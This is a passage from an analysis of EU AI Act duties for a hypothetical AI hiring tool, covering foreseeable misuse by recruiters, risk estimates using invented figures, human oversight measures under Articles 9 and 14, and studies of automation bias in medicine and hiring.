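*Recital 65* encourages providers to involve experts and outside stakeholders, when relevant, in choosing risk management measures. It makes sense to involve them earlier too, when identifying misuses. Recruiters know which instructions their colleagues ignore, and trade unions may well realise sooner than software engineers that a system could be used in redundancy decisions.

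### Risk sources in the Act itself

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) examined how far the Act gives providers a ready-made list of risks. They divided Articles 8 to 15 into 111 candidate requirements, based on the paragraph structure and the words "shall", "must" and "may". They then removed 24 that imposed no separate duty on providers or deployers, such as permissions and powers of the Commission, which left 87.

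Four people with backgrounds in AI engineering and research classified the 87 requirements and found that 27 directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, 40 dealt with processes and 20 dealt with documentation. They also wrote short labels for the risk sources they saw, and two researchers merged these 107 labels into a list of 40. The list includes unrepresentative data, automation bias and the lack of a way to stop the system.

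None of the 18 requirements in Article 9 names a risk source, so providers must look for risks and work out for themselves what they are. Eight of the twelve requirements in Article 14 do address risk sources. The only entry for misuse in the list of risk sources is "unwanted misuse", which comes from Article 13. The provider of a hiring tool would learn from this entry that it must consider misuse, but not that recruiters might reject people automatically.

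The figure of 27 is approximate because of limits in the study. Schnitzer and colleagues left out the recitals, where the Act describes most fully how to identify misuse. The four raters also worked at the same institution, and they agreed least about which requirements address an AI-specific risk, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The absence of risk sources in Article 9, however, is easy to confirm by reading the article.

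The researchers describe their list as a minimum and a starting point. A provider can also use it as a set of prompts. For "automation bias", for example, the provider can ask what a recruiter who trusted the ranking too much would do, and identify several misuses.

### A worked estimate

Suppose the provider of the hiring tool has identified four misuses. All the figures here are invented. Over a year, 10,000 people apply for jobs through the tool, and some employers also use it on their own staff.

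| Misuse | People exposed | Share wrongly rejected or selected | People harmed | Harm to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters automatically reject everyone below a cut-off | 2,000 applicants | 5% | 100 | Loses the chance of a job |
| Recruiters open applications but don't read them | 1,000 applicants | 5% | 50 | Loses the chance of a job |
| Recruiters rank CVs in a language the tool doesn't support | 200 applicants | 20% | 40 | Loses the chance of a job, possibly through discrimination |
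| Employers rank their own staff to choose redundancies | 300 employees | 10% | 30 | Loses an existing job |

For automatic rejection, the provider assumes that recruiters who use a cut-off handle 20% of the 10,000 applicants, or 2,000 people. If the tool wrongly rejects 5% of them, 100 people lose their chance without any human review. The provider shouldn't add up the last figure in each row, because the same person could appear in more than one row. For example, an applicant with a CV in an unsupported language might also fall below an automatic cut-off.

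Recruiters make mistakes even when they read carefully, so the misuse does not account for all 100 wrong rejections. If careful reading would have prevented 70 of them, the misuse caused those 70, and the other 30 would have happened anyway. The 100 is the number of errors that escape human oversight, and the 70 is the number that careful oversight would have prevented.

Both percentages would be uncertain. The provider could estimate the share of automatic rejections from the tool's logs. For example, 3,800 rejections in the same second would be hard to explain any other way. To estimate the error rate, it could ask experienced recruiters to read a random sample of the rejected applications. If the share could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, and the error rate from 2% to 10%, the number of people harmed could range from 20 to 400. The provider should record this range along with its best guess.

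### Choices that change the estimate

The result also depends on what the provider counts. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) notes that AI risks vary with the scale of use, the context, and even the definition of risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* shows how large the effect can be. In the hiring example, automatic rejection has a 1% chance of wrongly excluding any particular applicant, but a practically 100% chance of wrongly excluding at least one person during the year. A provider could use either figure, so the paper recommends reporting estimates under more than one interpretation.

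Missing data can also make a risk look smaller. If a provider equates probability with the frequency of recorded harm, it can keep its estimate at zero by never checking. The paper calls this kind of self-serving choice "risk hacking". One remedy is to use the upper end of the plausible range. If recruiters reread 300 automatically rejected applications and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (3 divided by 300), by a common statistical rule of thumb. That would mean up to 20 wrong rejections among the 2,000 applicants.

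Severity is harder to measure than probability, especially for harms to fundamental rights. A provider can combine the two by multiplying the number of people harmed by the severity of the harm. Automatic rejection harms 100 people and use of the tool for redundancies harms 30, so automatic rejection is worse unless losing a job is more than about 3.3 times as bad as losing the chance of one, which the provider cannot determine by testing.

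*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* favours considering severity first, partly because multiplying severity by probability can make a rare but extreme harm seem minor. It suggests ranking harms by severity, which avoids assigning a value to a right such as non-discrimination. A provider following this advice would investigate the redundancy case thoroughly even if it expected few employers to try it. This seems sensible for foreseeable misuse in general, since how often it will happen is usually the least certain part of an estimate made before sale.

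### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Article 9 requires the residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Teichmann notes that the Act has no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or intrusion into privacy. The draft standard, prEN 18228, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't set an acceptable level either. An annex discusses how to establish such criteria for interferences with fundamental rights.

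The provider therefore sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and may be tempted to make them lenient. Schuett argues that a provider must weigh risks against benefits and can't rely only on its own appetite for risk, because the Act exists to protect other people. It would help if the provider set the criteria before seeing the estimates and recorded its reasons, so that an authority could at least see whether it had relaxed them to fit the results.

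Suppose the provider decides in advance that no more than one applicant in 1,000 should lose a chance through an error that nobody had an opportunity to correct. With 10,000 applicants, the limit is ten people. The estimate of 100 is ten times the limit, and even the lowest figure in the range, 20, is twice the limit, so the provider doesn't need a more precise estimate to know that it has to act. To meet the limit at the same error rate, it would have to reduce the share of applicants exposed to automatic rejection from 20% to 2%.

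### When the list is long enough

Four misuses would be too few for a real hiring tool, but the Act doesn't specify how many a provider must identify. Schuett notes that providers need to know when they may stop looking, yet shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by stopping early. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that the greater a risk's potential impact, the more effort the provider must put into foreseeing it. The provider of the hiring tool could reasonably spend an afternoon on misuses that would only delay replies to applicants, and several weeks on those that could exclude people because of their ethnicity.

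The rule is sensible but hard to apply to a misuse nobody has thought of, because its impact is also unknown. A provider can instead list the worst things that could happen to an applicant or employee and work backwards to the behaviour that might cause them.

The length of the list also depends on how finely the provider divides misuses. Rejecting every applicant below the top 200 and rejecting every applicant with a score under 60 can share an entry if they cause the same harm and the same oversight measure would deal with both. Rejecting applicants and selecting employees for redundancy need separate entries, because they affect different people and a safeguard on the rejection screen would not protect the employees.

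A more practical sign that the list is nearly complete is that further work mostly produces variations on existing entries. This is only convincing if the provider has tried different methods and considered every type of user and every stage of the work, because a team that keeps repeating the same exercise will stop having new ideas even if the list is incomplete.

A provider can roughly estimate how many misuses it has missed by having two teams look for them separately. Biologists developed this method to count animals, and software engineers have adapted it to estimate undiscovered faults. Suppose one team finds twelve misuses and the other finds ten, with eight in common. Together they have found fourteen. Multiplying twelve by ten and dividing by eight gives an estimated total of fifteen, so they may have missed about one. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that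 all misuses are equally easy to find. Colleagues from the same company tend to overlook the same things, so the true total is probably higher. For this reason, it is better to include some recruiters in one of the teams.

All these checks depend on the system having a limited set of tasks, which a general-purpose system does not have. Even for a hiring tool, the list is complete only for the time being, because Article 9 requires regular review for as long as the system exists. New screens, new types of customer and reports of unexpected uses are good reasons to revisit the list.

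The provider can record every misuse it considered in its risk management file, which holds the records that the risk management process produces. To avoid overwhelming the overseer, the provider can share a much shorter list of the misuses that the overseer can detect and act on.

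## How an identified misuse becomes an oversight measure

For most misuses on its list, a provider should consider changing the system before turning to an oversight measure. If a change would make the misuse impossible, the provider should normally make it, because an overseer who has to catch the misuse every time will sometimes miss it. Article 9(5) of the AI Act sets this order of priority, and Article 14 governs what the overseer must be able to do about the remaining misuses.

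### The order of risk reduction

Article 9(5), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to address risks through design first, as far as technically feasible, then to add controls for the risks that design can't eliminate, and to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Providers must also consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect deployers to have, and the setting where deployers will probably use the system. For example, a company that sells its hiring tool to restaurants can't rely on a safeguard that only an experienced recruiter could operate.

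Human oversight is mostly a control measure, although it overlaps with design. A screen that blocks a rejection until someone has opened the application is part of the software, but it helps only if that person then reads the application. How much a measure depends on someone's attention matters more than whether it is classed as design or control, and providers should start with the measures that depend on it least.

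The invented figures for the hiring tool show why the order matters. Recruiters automatically reject 2,000 applicants a year, the tool is wrong about 5% of them, and the provider has set a limit of ten wrong rejections without human review. If the provider relies on oversight alone, and overseers read three quarters of the applications before the rejections go out, 500 go unread and 25 people are wrongly rejected without review, which is over the limit.

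Suppose the provider first removes the bulk rejection button and the cut-off setting. Only employers who connect their own software can still automate rejections, which affects 400 applicants. Without oversight, 20 of them would be wrongly rejected, so the design change is not enough either. But if overseers read three quarters of the 400 applications, about five of the 100 applicants whose applications remain unread are wrongly rejected, which is within the limit. The overseers then read 300 applications, instead of the 1,500 they would have to read without the design change.

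Article 9(3) presumably stops "as far as technically feasible" from requiring a provider to make its product useless, because it limits the whole article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce. Without that limit, the phrase, taken literally, could require the provider to remove the scores from its ranking tool. Removing them is feasible and would prevent automatic rejection by score, but the tool would no longer rank, so nobody would buy it. The provider should still record why it kept the scores.

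The contents list of the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, has a clause called "Hierarchy of risk control", followed by clauses on implementing and verifying the measures, evaluating the residual risk and checking that risk control is complete. This order makes sense because a provider can't credit a measure with reducing a risk until it has checked that the measure works.

### Which risks are left for the overseer

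Article 14(2) directs oversight in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, so the provider needs a fairly good idea of these residual risks before deciding what the overseer should look for. Oversight still has to cover other risks, since "in particular" does not mean "only", but the provider should concentrate the overseer's limited time on the residual ones.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for human oversight that grew out of a 2025 seminar in Germany with specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and treats it as one layer of risk management because it can't address every risk. Under this framework, oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity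 of harm, so a recruiter who watches the screen all day and never prevents a wrong rejection is not providing effective oversight.

Recital 65 makes the overseer's job harder in one respect, because it does not require providers to address foreseeable misuse with additional training for the system. "Additional training" here most naturally means further training of the AI model. Suppose the hiring tool works in English and German, and recruiters upload Polish CVs. The provider does not have to retrain the model on Polish, even though that might be the most effective remedy.

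The provider is still responsible for addressing the misuse. It could add a language check that withholds the score and passes the application to a person, which would take ordinary programming but no retraining of the ranking model. The recital therefore means relying more on controls, instructions and overseers, but it doesn't excuse the provider from all design changes. It also applies only to misuse. If the tool gives carers low scores even when recruiters follow the manual, the fault lies in its intended use, and the provider may well have to retrain the model.

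### Built-in measures and measures for the deployer

Article 14(3) allows measures to be built into the system or specified for the deployer without ranking the two, but the order in Article 9(5) favours building them in where possible. A built-in measure works even if the deployer has never read the manual. Specifying a measure for the deployer is better when it depends on local knowledge, such as which member of staff is independent enough to question the head of recruitment.

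*Regulating AI Agents* criticises this arrangement because, on its reading, providers must specify measures for deployers but deployers do not have to carry them out. That reading seems to go too far, because Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures and Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) also reads Article 26 as a duty to take technical and organisational measures that ensure use according to the instructions.

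The criticism still matters in practice, because a provider can't see whether a deployer follows the manual. The provider of the hiring tool can reduce this problem by building part of the deployer's task into the tool. If a second recruiter is supposed to reread some rejected applications each week, the tool can pick the applications, send them to the recruiter and record whether anyone opened them.

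A measure for the deployer also has to be realistic. The checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* includes questions on whether such measures are "appropriate and feasible" and whether the provider has explained how to implement them. A company with one recruiter can't have a second recruiter reread anything, so a provider that sells to small firms needs to offer them an alternative.

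### What the overseer must be able to do

The five items in Article 14(4) are all abilities that the provider must give the overseer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that the article requires a person who is able to override the system, not merely one who is present. The paper adds that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a provider likewise can't get an exemption from the high-risk class by adding a person who is in fact unable to overturn the output.

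**Understanding and monitoring.** Gaube and colleagues identify three conditions for successful monitoring, and the hiring tool could fail any of them. The information has to be available, but a record of 3,800 rejections in one second doesn't help a recruiter if it is in a file that only the IT department opens. The overseer has to notice the information, which is unlikely if it is one of forty lines on a dashboard. The overseer also has to interpret it correctly and not dismiss it as a display error.

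**Staying aware of automation bias.** The recruitment checklist mentions design choices that may reduce over-reliance, such as showing several alternatives instead of a single prediction. Experiments need to test whether these choices work.

A recruiter interpreting the tool's scores needs to know how much weight to give small differences. Suppose rescanning the same CV can move its score by two points. The tool should then show an applicant in 200th place with 61.3 and one in 201st place with 61.1 as roughly equal. The checklist includes a question about guidance for nearly identical scores. It also includes a warning that explanations from another company's general-purpose model may be unreliable, so a fluent paragraph about why an applicant scored badly could mislead the recruiter more than the score alone would.

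Paragraph 4 distinguishes several ways of rejecting the tool's output. The overseer may decide not to use the tool for a vacancy, perhaps because the job is too unusual. The overseer may also disregard a score and judge the application independently, override the ranking by moving an applicant up, or reverse a rejection that has already gone out. Reversal needs the most preparation, because the tool must keep the application and the vacancy must still be open.

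**Intervening or stopping.** What counts as halting in a safe state is less obvious for a hiring tool than for a machine tool, where it usually means the blade stops moving. If pressing "stop" prevents new rankings but lets 600 queued rejections go out, the system has halted in an unsafe state. It would be better to freeze the queue and list the applicants the tool has already processed, so that someone can check them. One of the checklist's questions covers what happens to earlier cases after a malfunction.

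A working override button is of little value if it is unpleasant to use. Gaube and colleagues include authority, willingness, effort and cost among the factors that determine whether an overseer can intervene. If rejecting a candidate takes one click but overriding the system takes a twelve-field form and an email to the manager, recruiters will rarely override it. A provider can test for this by counting the steps each action takes.

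*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* states that a regulator can verify such abilities no better than a client can, which is too pessimistic about built-in measures. An authority can press the stop button, see what happens to the queue and ask for the override logs. But it can't easily tell whether a particular recruiter would have dared to overrule the tool, and a log with no overrides could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is paying attention.

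### Two people for a biometric match

Under Article 14(5), at least two people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it. A second reviewer catches more mistakes when working separately from the first. Suppose a stadium lawfully compares visitors' faces with a list of banned fans, and the system produces 200 false matches in a season. Each reviewer, working alone, wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, they both confirm about two of the 200 (200 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, they both confirm about 20, as many as one reviewer would alone. The actual number will usually be between 2 and 20, because a blurred photograph can fool both reviewers even when they work separately.

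Adding a second person can make oversight worse if each leaves responsibility to the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers, and their remedy was to define the roles more clearly. For a biometric system, the provider could also hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has entered one, and block any action on the match until both have answered.

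Where the exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum applies, it removes only the need for two separate checks. The rest of Article 14 still applies, so a border guard checking a match without a colleague must be able to understand it and reject it.

### The draft standard on human oversight

A provider that wants more detail than Article 14 offers will probably turn to prEN 18229-3, the draft European standard on human oversight. According to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British national standards body, BSI, it is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. DIN publishes the draft's contents list, which shows the topics covered but not what a provider would have to do about them.

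The main clause begins with the objectives of oversight and then connects oversight to risk management. The next headings cover identifying risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", selecting and documenting measures, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, "overload and conflict", and reviewing oversight assignments. Later headings cover measures for the deployer, automation bias, interpreting outputs and biometric identification. Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output each have their own heading, as does the transition to a safe state.

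The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the ordinary sense of these terms, a recruiter who rereads last week's rejections is reviewing retrospectively, one who steps in when the tool reports an unusually fast series of rejections is responding to an alert, and one who watches every decision as it happens is monitoring continuously. Continuous monitoring may be less safe than it sounds because, as Gaube and colleagues point out, people are bad at watching a screen on which almost nothing goes wrong.

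Gaube and colleagues divide oversight by who does it and at what level. Real-time overseers deal with individual outputs, systemic overseers look at the system's behaviour over many cases, and compliance overseers check legal and contractual obligations. In their hiring example, a system scores recorded video interviews. A hiring manager receives warnings about poor sound or transcription errors for individual applicants, a technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem concerns fairness.

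This division helps detect harms that no single case reveals. Each carer's low score may look plausible to the recruiter who reads that application, while a comparison of 500 scores would show the pattern. In the example, reviewers could still miss errors because there are many applicants and limited time for review. The researchers worked through the case on paper, so it is a good guide to what a provider should consider, but it is not evidence that three levels of oversight prevent more harm than one.

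The draft risk management standard, dated May 2026, refers to a part 1 of the framework that covers "logging, transparency and human oversight", but oversight now has its own draft, part 3. The drafters will presumably correct the reference, but until then a provider should check that it is following the right document.

### Having enough time to intervene

Whatever the final standard requires, an overseer can prevent a harm in real time only if

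detection time + decision time + action time < time until the harm occurs.

Suppose an employer's software sends rejection emails ten minutes after the hiring tool produces its ranking. The overseer gets an alert two minutes after the ranking, needs five minutes to review the batch and decide, and needs one more minute to stop it. The overseer can therefore stop the emails after eight minutes, two minutes before they go out. If the overseer is at lunch and sees the alert forty minutes after the ranking, the same steps end at 46 minutes, 36 minutes after the emails went out.

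The provider should therefore plan for a slow response, such as an alert on a Friday evening that nobody reads until Monday. Delaying the harm is usually easier than making people respond faster. The hiring tool could hold every automated rejection for one full working day. Applicants would hardly notice, and the overseer would have a day to intervene instead of ten minutes.

The provider also has to determine when the harm becomes irreversible. An employer can correct a mistaken rejection while the vacancy is open. If vacancies typically stay open for three weeks, a weekly review of rejected applications can catch some mistakes in time, whereas a monthly review will often be too late. Retrospective review can therefore prevent lasting harm as well as record it, as long as the harm stays reversible for longer than the interval between reviews.

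In some cases no person can act in time. For example, an AI agent connected to the ranking tool could invite the top ten applicants within a second. The simplest solution is to make the agent wait for a person's approval. If waiting would defeat the purpose of the system, people have to set limits in advance, such as how many invitations the agent may send and which vacancies it may handle.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that such advance oversight is compatible with Article 14, and matches its design requirements to the abilities in paragraph 4. *Regulating AI Agents* expresses more doubt, because paragraph 4 assumes a degree of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. The disagreement largely depends on whether a limit set in advance counts as oversight when the agent later acts.

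Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, so advance limits are probably not sufficient by themselves. Somebody should also be able to see how often the agent reaches its limits, change them and shut it down. Recital 73 supports using both, since it refers to built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override and to a system that responds to its human operator. (The recruitment checklist reprints this passage but labels it recital 65.)

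### Having enough time to review

Holding rejections for a day helps only if someone can read the applications in that time. Suppose the 400 applicants whom employers' software still rejects automatically all applied for the same vacancy, and one overseer has six hours to read their applications. With no breaks, the overseer has 54 seconds per application to open the file, decide and record the decision.

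If careful reading takes three minutes, the overseer can read 120 applications in six hours, which leaves 280 unread. At an error rate of 5%, 14 of those applicants are wrongly rejected without a proper review, which is over the provider's limit of ten. Reading three quarters of the applications, as assumed earlier, would take 15 hours. Two overseers with six hours each could read 240, leaving 160 unread and about eight people wrongly rejected. The provider could therefore specify two overseers for a vacancy of this size, or have the tool extend the hold until someone has read enough applications.

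The overseer might instead spend 54 seconds on each of the 400 applications, and the records would show a complete review. This is probably more likely, because it lets everyone finish work on time. A provider that counts every opened application as reviewed will then underestimate the residual risk. It should test how many planted errors recruiters find in 54 seconds and in three minutes per application, and use the results in its estimate.

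Reading a sample takes less time, but it mainly shows whether there are errors and catches few of them. If the weekly check covers 60 of 2,000 rejected applications and 5% of the rejections are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is about 95% (1 − 0.95^60). But the sample will contain only about three of the 100 wrongly rejected people, and whether the other 97 rejections are corrected depends on what the employer does next. A provider that specifies sampling should therefore also specify what happens after a bad result, such as a full review or a halt to automated rejections.

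Alerts can also create too much work. Suppose the tool sends an alert when a recruiter rejects applications faster than anyone could read them. Out of 1,000 sessions in a month, 20 involve unread rejections, and the alert catches 18 of them. It also goes off in 10% of the other 980 sessions, perhaps because those recruiters had read the applications the day before. The overseer receives 116 alerts, and 18 of them (about 16%) are genuine. After a few weeks, many overseers will stop checking the alerts. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% would leave about 38 alerts, nearly half of them genuine.

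### Matching each misuse to a measure

The recruitment checklist brings these decisions together in one question about Article 14. It asks providers to justify their choices "by mapping each identified risk (or misuse scenario) to the corresponding oversight measure". A related question under Article 9 covers each misuse's likelihood and potential harm, and where in the system the provider addresses it. For the four misuses of the hiring tool, the result could look like this:

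| Misuse | Change to the system | Oversight measure | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters automatically reject everyone below a cut-off | No cut-off setting or bulk rejection; a one-day hold on rejections from other software | The tool alerts an overseer, who reads the held applications and can cancel the rejections | Employers apply the cut-off outside the tool |
| Recruiters open applications but don't read them | Each rejection needs a reason that refers to the application | The tool flags implausibly fast rejections; a second recruiter rereads a weekly sample | Recruiters paste in the same reason every time |
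| Recruiters rank CVs in a language the tool doesn't support | A language check withholds the score | The employer assigns someone who reads the language | The check misses CVs that mix languages |
| Employers rank their own staff to choose redundancies | The tool accepts CVs only for an open vacancy | Someone outside the management team reviews uploads of current employees' CVs | Employers invent a vacancy |

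The unsupported language case requires very little of the overseer, because the tool can recognise the problem and withhold the score. Oversight is much harder in the redundancy case, because the managers who want to use the tool this way may also choose the overseer, and an employee who reports to them will struggle to stop them. For that case, the provider should put most of its effort into the measures in the design column and should not assume that the oversight measure will achieve much.

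Software that rejects applications automatically and a recruiter who rejects them without reading them could trigger similar alerts, since both produce many rejections in a short time. The alert should therefore show whether the rejections came from a recruiter's account or from connected software, so the overseer knows whether to talk to the recruiter or stop the software.

The checklist also covers how the system's logs distinguish misuse from intended use. In one of its examples, someone uses a tool for screening engineers to screen executives. Log entries give the overseer something to review and let the provider check its estimate of how often the misuse happens, but they don't protect an executive who has already been wrongly rejected.

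Measures can also interfere with each other, and Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider the combined effect of the Act's requirements. For example, requiring a written reason for each rejection should slow down recruiters who don't read, but it slows down everyone else too. If a reason takes 30 seconds to type, 400 rejections take an extra three hours and 20 minutes, more than half of the overseer's six hours.

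### Misuses that oversight cannot stop

Suppose a recruiter downloads the ranking as a spreadsheet, deletes everyone below the top 200 and sends the rejections from an ordinary email account. The tool's alerts, hold and stop button may all work, but they don't affect the spreadsheet, and the tool has no record of the rejections.

The provider can make this harder by leaving the scores out of downloads and recording who downloads what, but it can't prevent a recruiter from copying 200 names by hand. It could also specify that the employer compare the number of applications with the number of decisions in the tool. If 4,000 people applied and the tool contains 200 decisions, someone should ask what happened to the other 3,800. This check would reveal the misuse only afterwards, but perhaps early enough for the employer to reconsider the applications.

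A recruiter might also paste the CVs into another company's chatbot and ask it to rank them. This could harm applicants just as much, but it is hardly a misuse of the hiring tool, because the recruiter isn't using the tool or its output. The spreadsheet is different because the harm comes from the tool's scores.

A provider should not count oversight as a measure against a misuse that oversight can't address. Suppose 300 applicants a year are rejected based on scores downloaded to spreadsheets, in addition to those rejected by connected software. At an error rate of 5%, 15 of the 300 are wrongly rejected, which exceeds the limit of ten even before counting any other misuse. Hiring more people to oversee the tool would not reduce these wrongful rejections. The provider would have to remove the scores from downloads, find another way to reduce the wrongful rejections, or conclude that the tool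 is not ready to sell.

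## When the human overseer relies too much on the system

Most oversight measures depend on someone checking the system's output. But a recruiter who oversees the hiring tool may approve whatever it recommends, either without opening the applications or after reading them with the score already in mind. The one-day hold on rejections and the stop button would then help nobody, even though both would work as designed.

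### Is approval without review a foreseeable misuse?

Relying too much on the hiring tool is arguably reasonably foreseeable misuse. The tool's manual requires recruiters to read every application, and predictable shortcuts, such as skipping that step, count as foreseeable misuse.

The argument against treating over-reliance as misuse relies on the structure of Article 14. Paragraph 2 covers foreseeable misuse, while paragraph 4(b) covers automation bias and requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of it. If over-reliance were misuse, the legislators would hardly have needed a separate and weaker provision. It also seems odd to call it misuse when a recruiter reads every application carefully but still gives the system's score too much weight.

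Paragraph 4 begins with the words "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", so awareness of automation bias is one way of meeting the duty on misuse, not an exception to it. This weakens the structural point. The point about the careful recruiter is stronger. Approving output without review breaks the instructions and is therefore foreseeable misuse, but a recruiter who reviews the output as instructed can still trust the score too much, which makes that a risk of intended use. The causes can differ too, since a recruiter who does not trust the tool at all may still approve rejections unread because of a backlog or an impatient manager.

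If skipping the review is misuse, the provider has to estimate how often recruiters will do it, reduce the risk and give somebody the means to notice. A provider that treated skipped reviews and over-reliance alike as automation bias might conclude that a warning in the manual was enough. The provider's duties are no lighter for over-reliance during a genuine review, because Article 9 also covers the risks of intended use, and Recital 65 relaxes the duty to retrain the system only in cases of misuse. The classification matters more for the employer, because skipping the review violates the duty under Article 26 to follow the instructions, while honest over-reliance usually doesn't.

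If the misuse is the overseer's own failure to review, the provider needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on that person, such as a second reviewer or a limit on how fast anyone can approve rejections.

Overreliance also matters under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated score, even if a person formally made it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) concludes that a decision can count as automated under the GDPR even when the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties under the AI Act. This could apply to an employer whose recruiters approve every ranking.

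### What experiments have found

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in medicine, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists.

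Doctors who use language models have a similar problem, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

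The 14 points combine the harm from over-reliance on wrong advice with the loss of helpful advice, because the comparison group received correct advice. A third group without AI would have separated the two. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did compare results with a baseline. Wrong recommendations pushed accuracy well below that baseline, so at least some of the harm comes from people following bad advice.

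In hiring, the errors are harder to see. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five candidates for a job within four minutes. Two white candidates and two from another racial group were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates for high-status jobs, the estimated probability that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates rose from 49% to 90%. When it recommended only the non-white candidates, the probability fell to 9%. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor sometimes shifted their choices towards them.

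Because the four candidates were equally qualified, following the AI never meant choosing a worse one, and participants had little reason to reject any single recommendation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people miss obvious mistakes. It is better evidence about discrimination, which can be visible only across hundreds of choices that each look reasonable. The participants came from an online panel, though, and professional recruiters might behave differently.

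The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). One group had no AI support when choosing between applicants, a second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants, and their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed in an earlier task.

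Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the AI's grades clearly favoured that person. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Yet people deciding alone tended to favour women, while those using the discriminatory AI favoured men. A system can therefore make decisions more discriminatory even if overseers often disagree with it.

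The researchers had also warned the third group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but that group followed it no less than the second group followed the fair AI. One possible reason is that following either AI would have earned most participants more money. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Joint Research Centre concluded in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

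### Where oversight helped

The best evidence in favour of oversight comes from recruiters doing their normal work. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, completed between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, an AI system suggested 100 candidates in a list that the recruiter could use or skip. The study divided the rate at which available women were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates and lower numbers mean women were under-represented.

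In the 37,070 jobs where recruiters looked at the list, the AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710. The people recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791, so their review corrected part of the imbalance. Recruiters then searched for more candidates themselves, which raised the ratio for everyone they contacted to 0.854. In jobs where they skipped the list, the ratio was 0.813. Recruiters chose when to skip it, often based on how difficult the job seemed, so the difference between 0.854 and 0.813 may partly reflect the kinds of jobs involved. The rise from 0.710 to 0.791 is more convincing because it comes from the same jobs.

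Conditions at Jobindex were favourable. The system did not contact candidates automatically, and recruiters looked at about 106 CVs per job with names, photographs and gender hidden. Candidates who received more scrutiny were also a more balanced group. The ratio varied from month to month, and Kaya and Bogers think workload is a plausible explanation, because Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each job during busy periods. An employer that buys a hiring tool to cut its recruiters' hours should not expect the same benefit.

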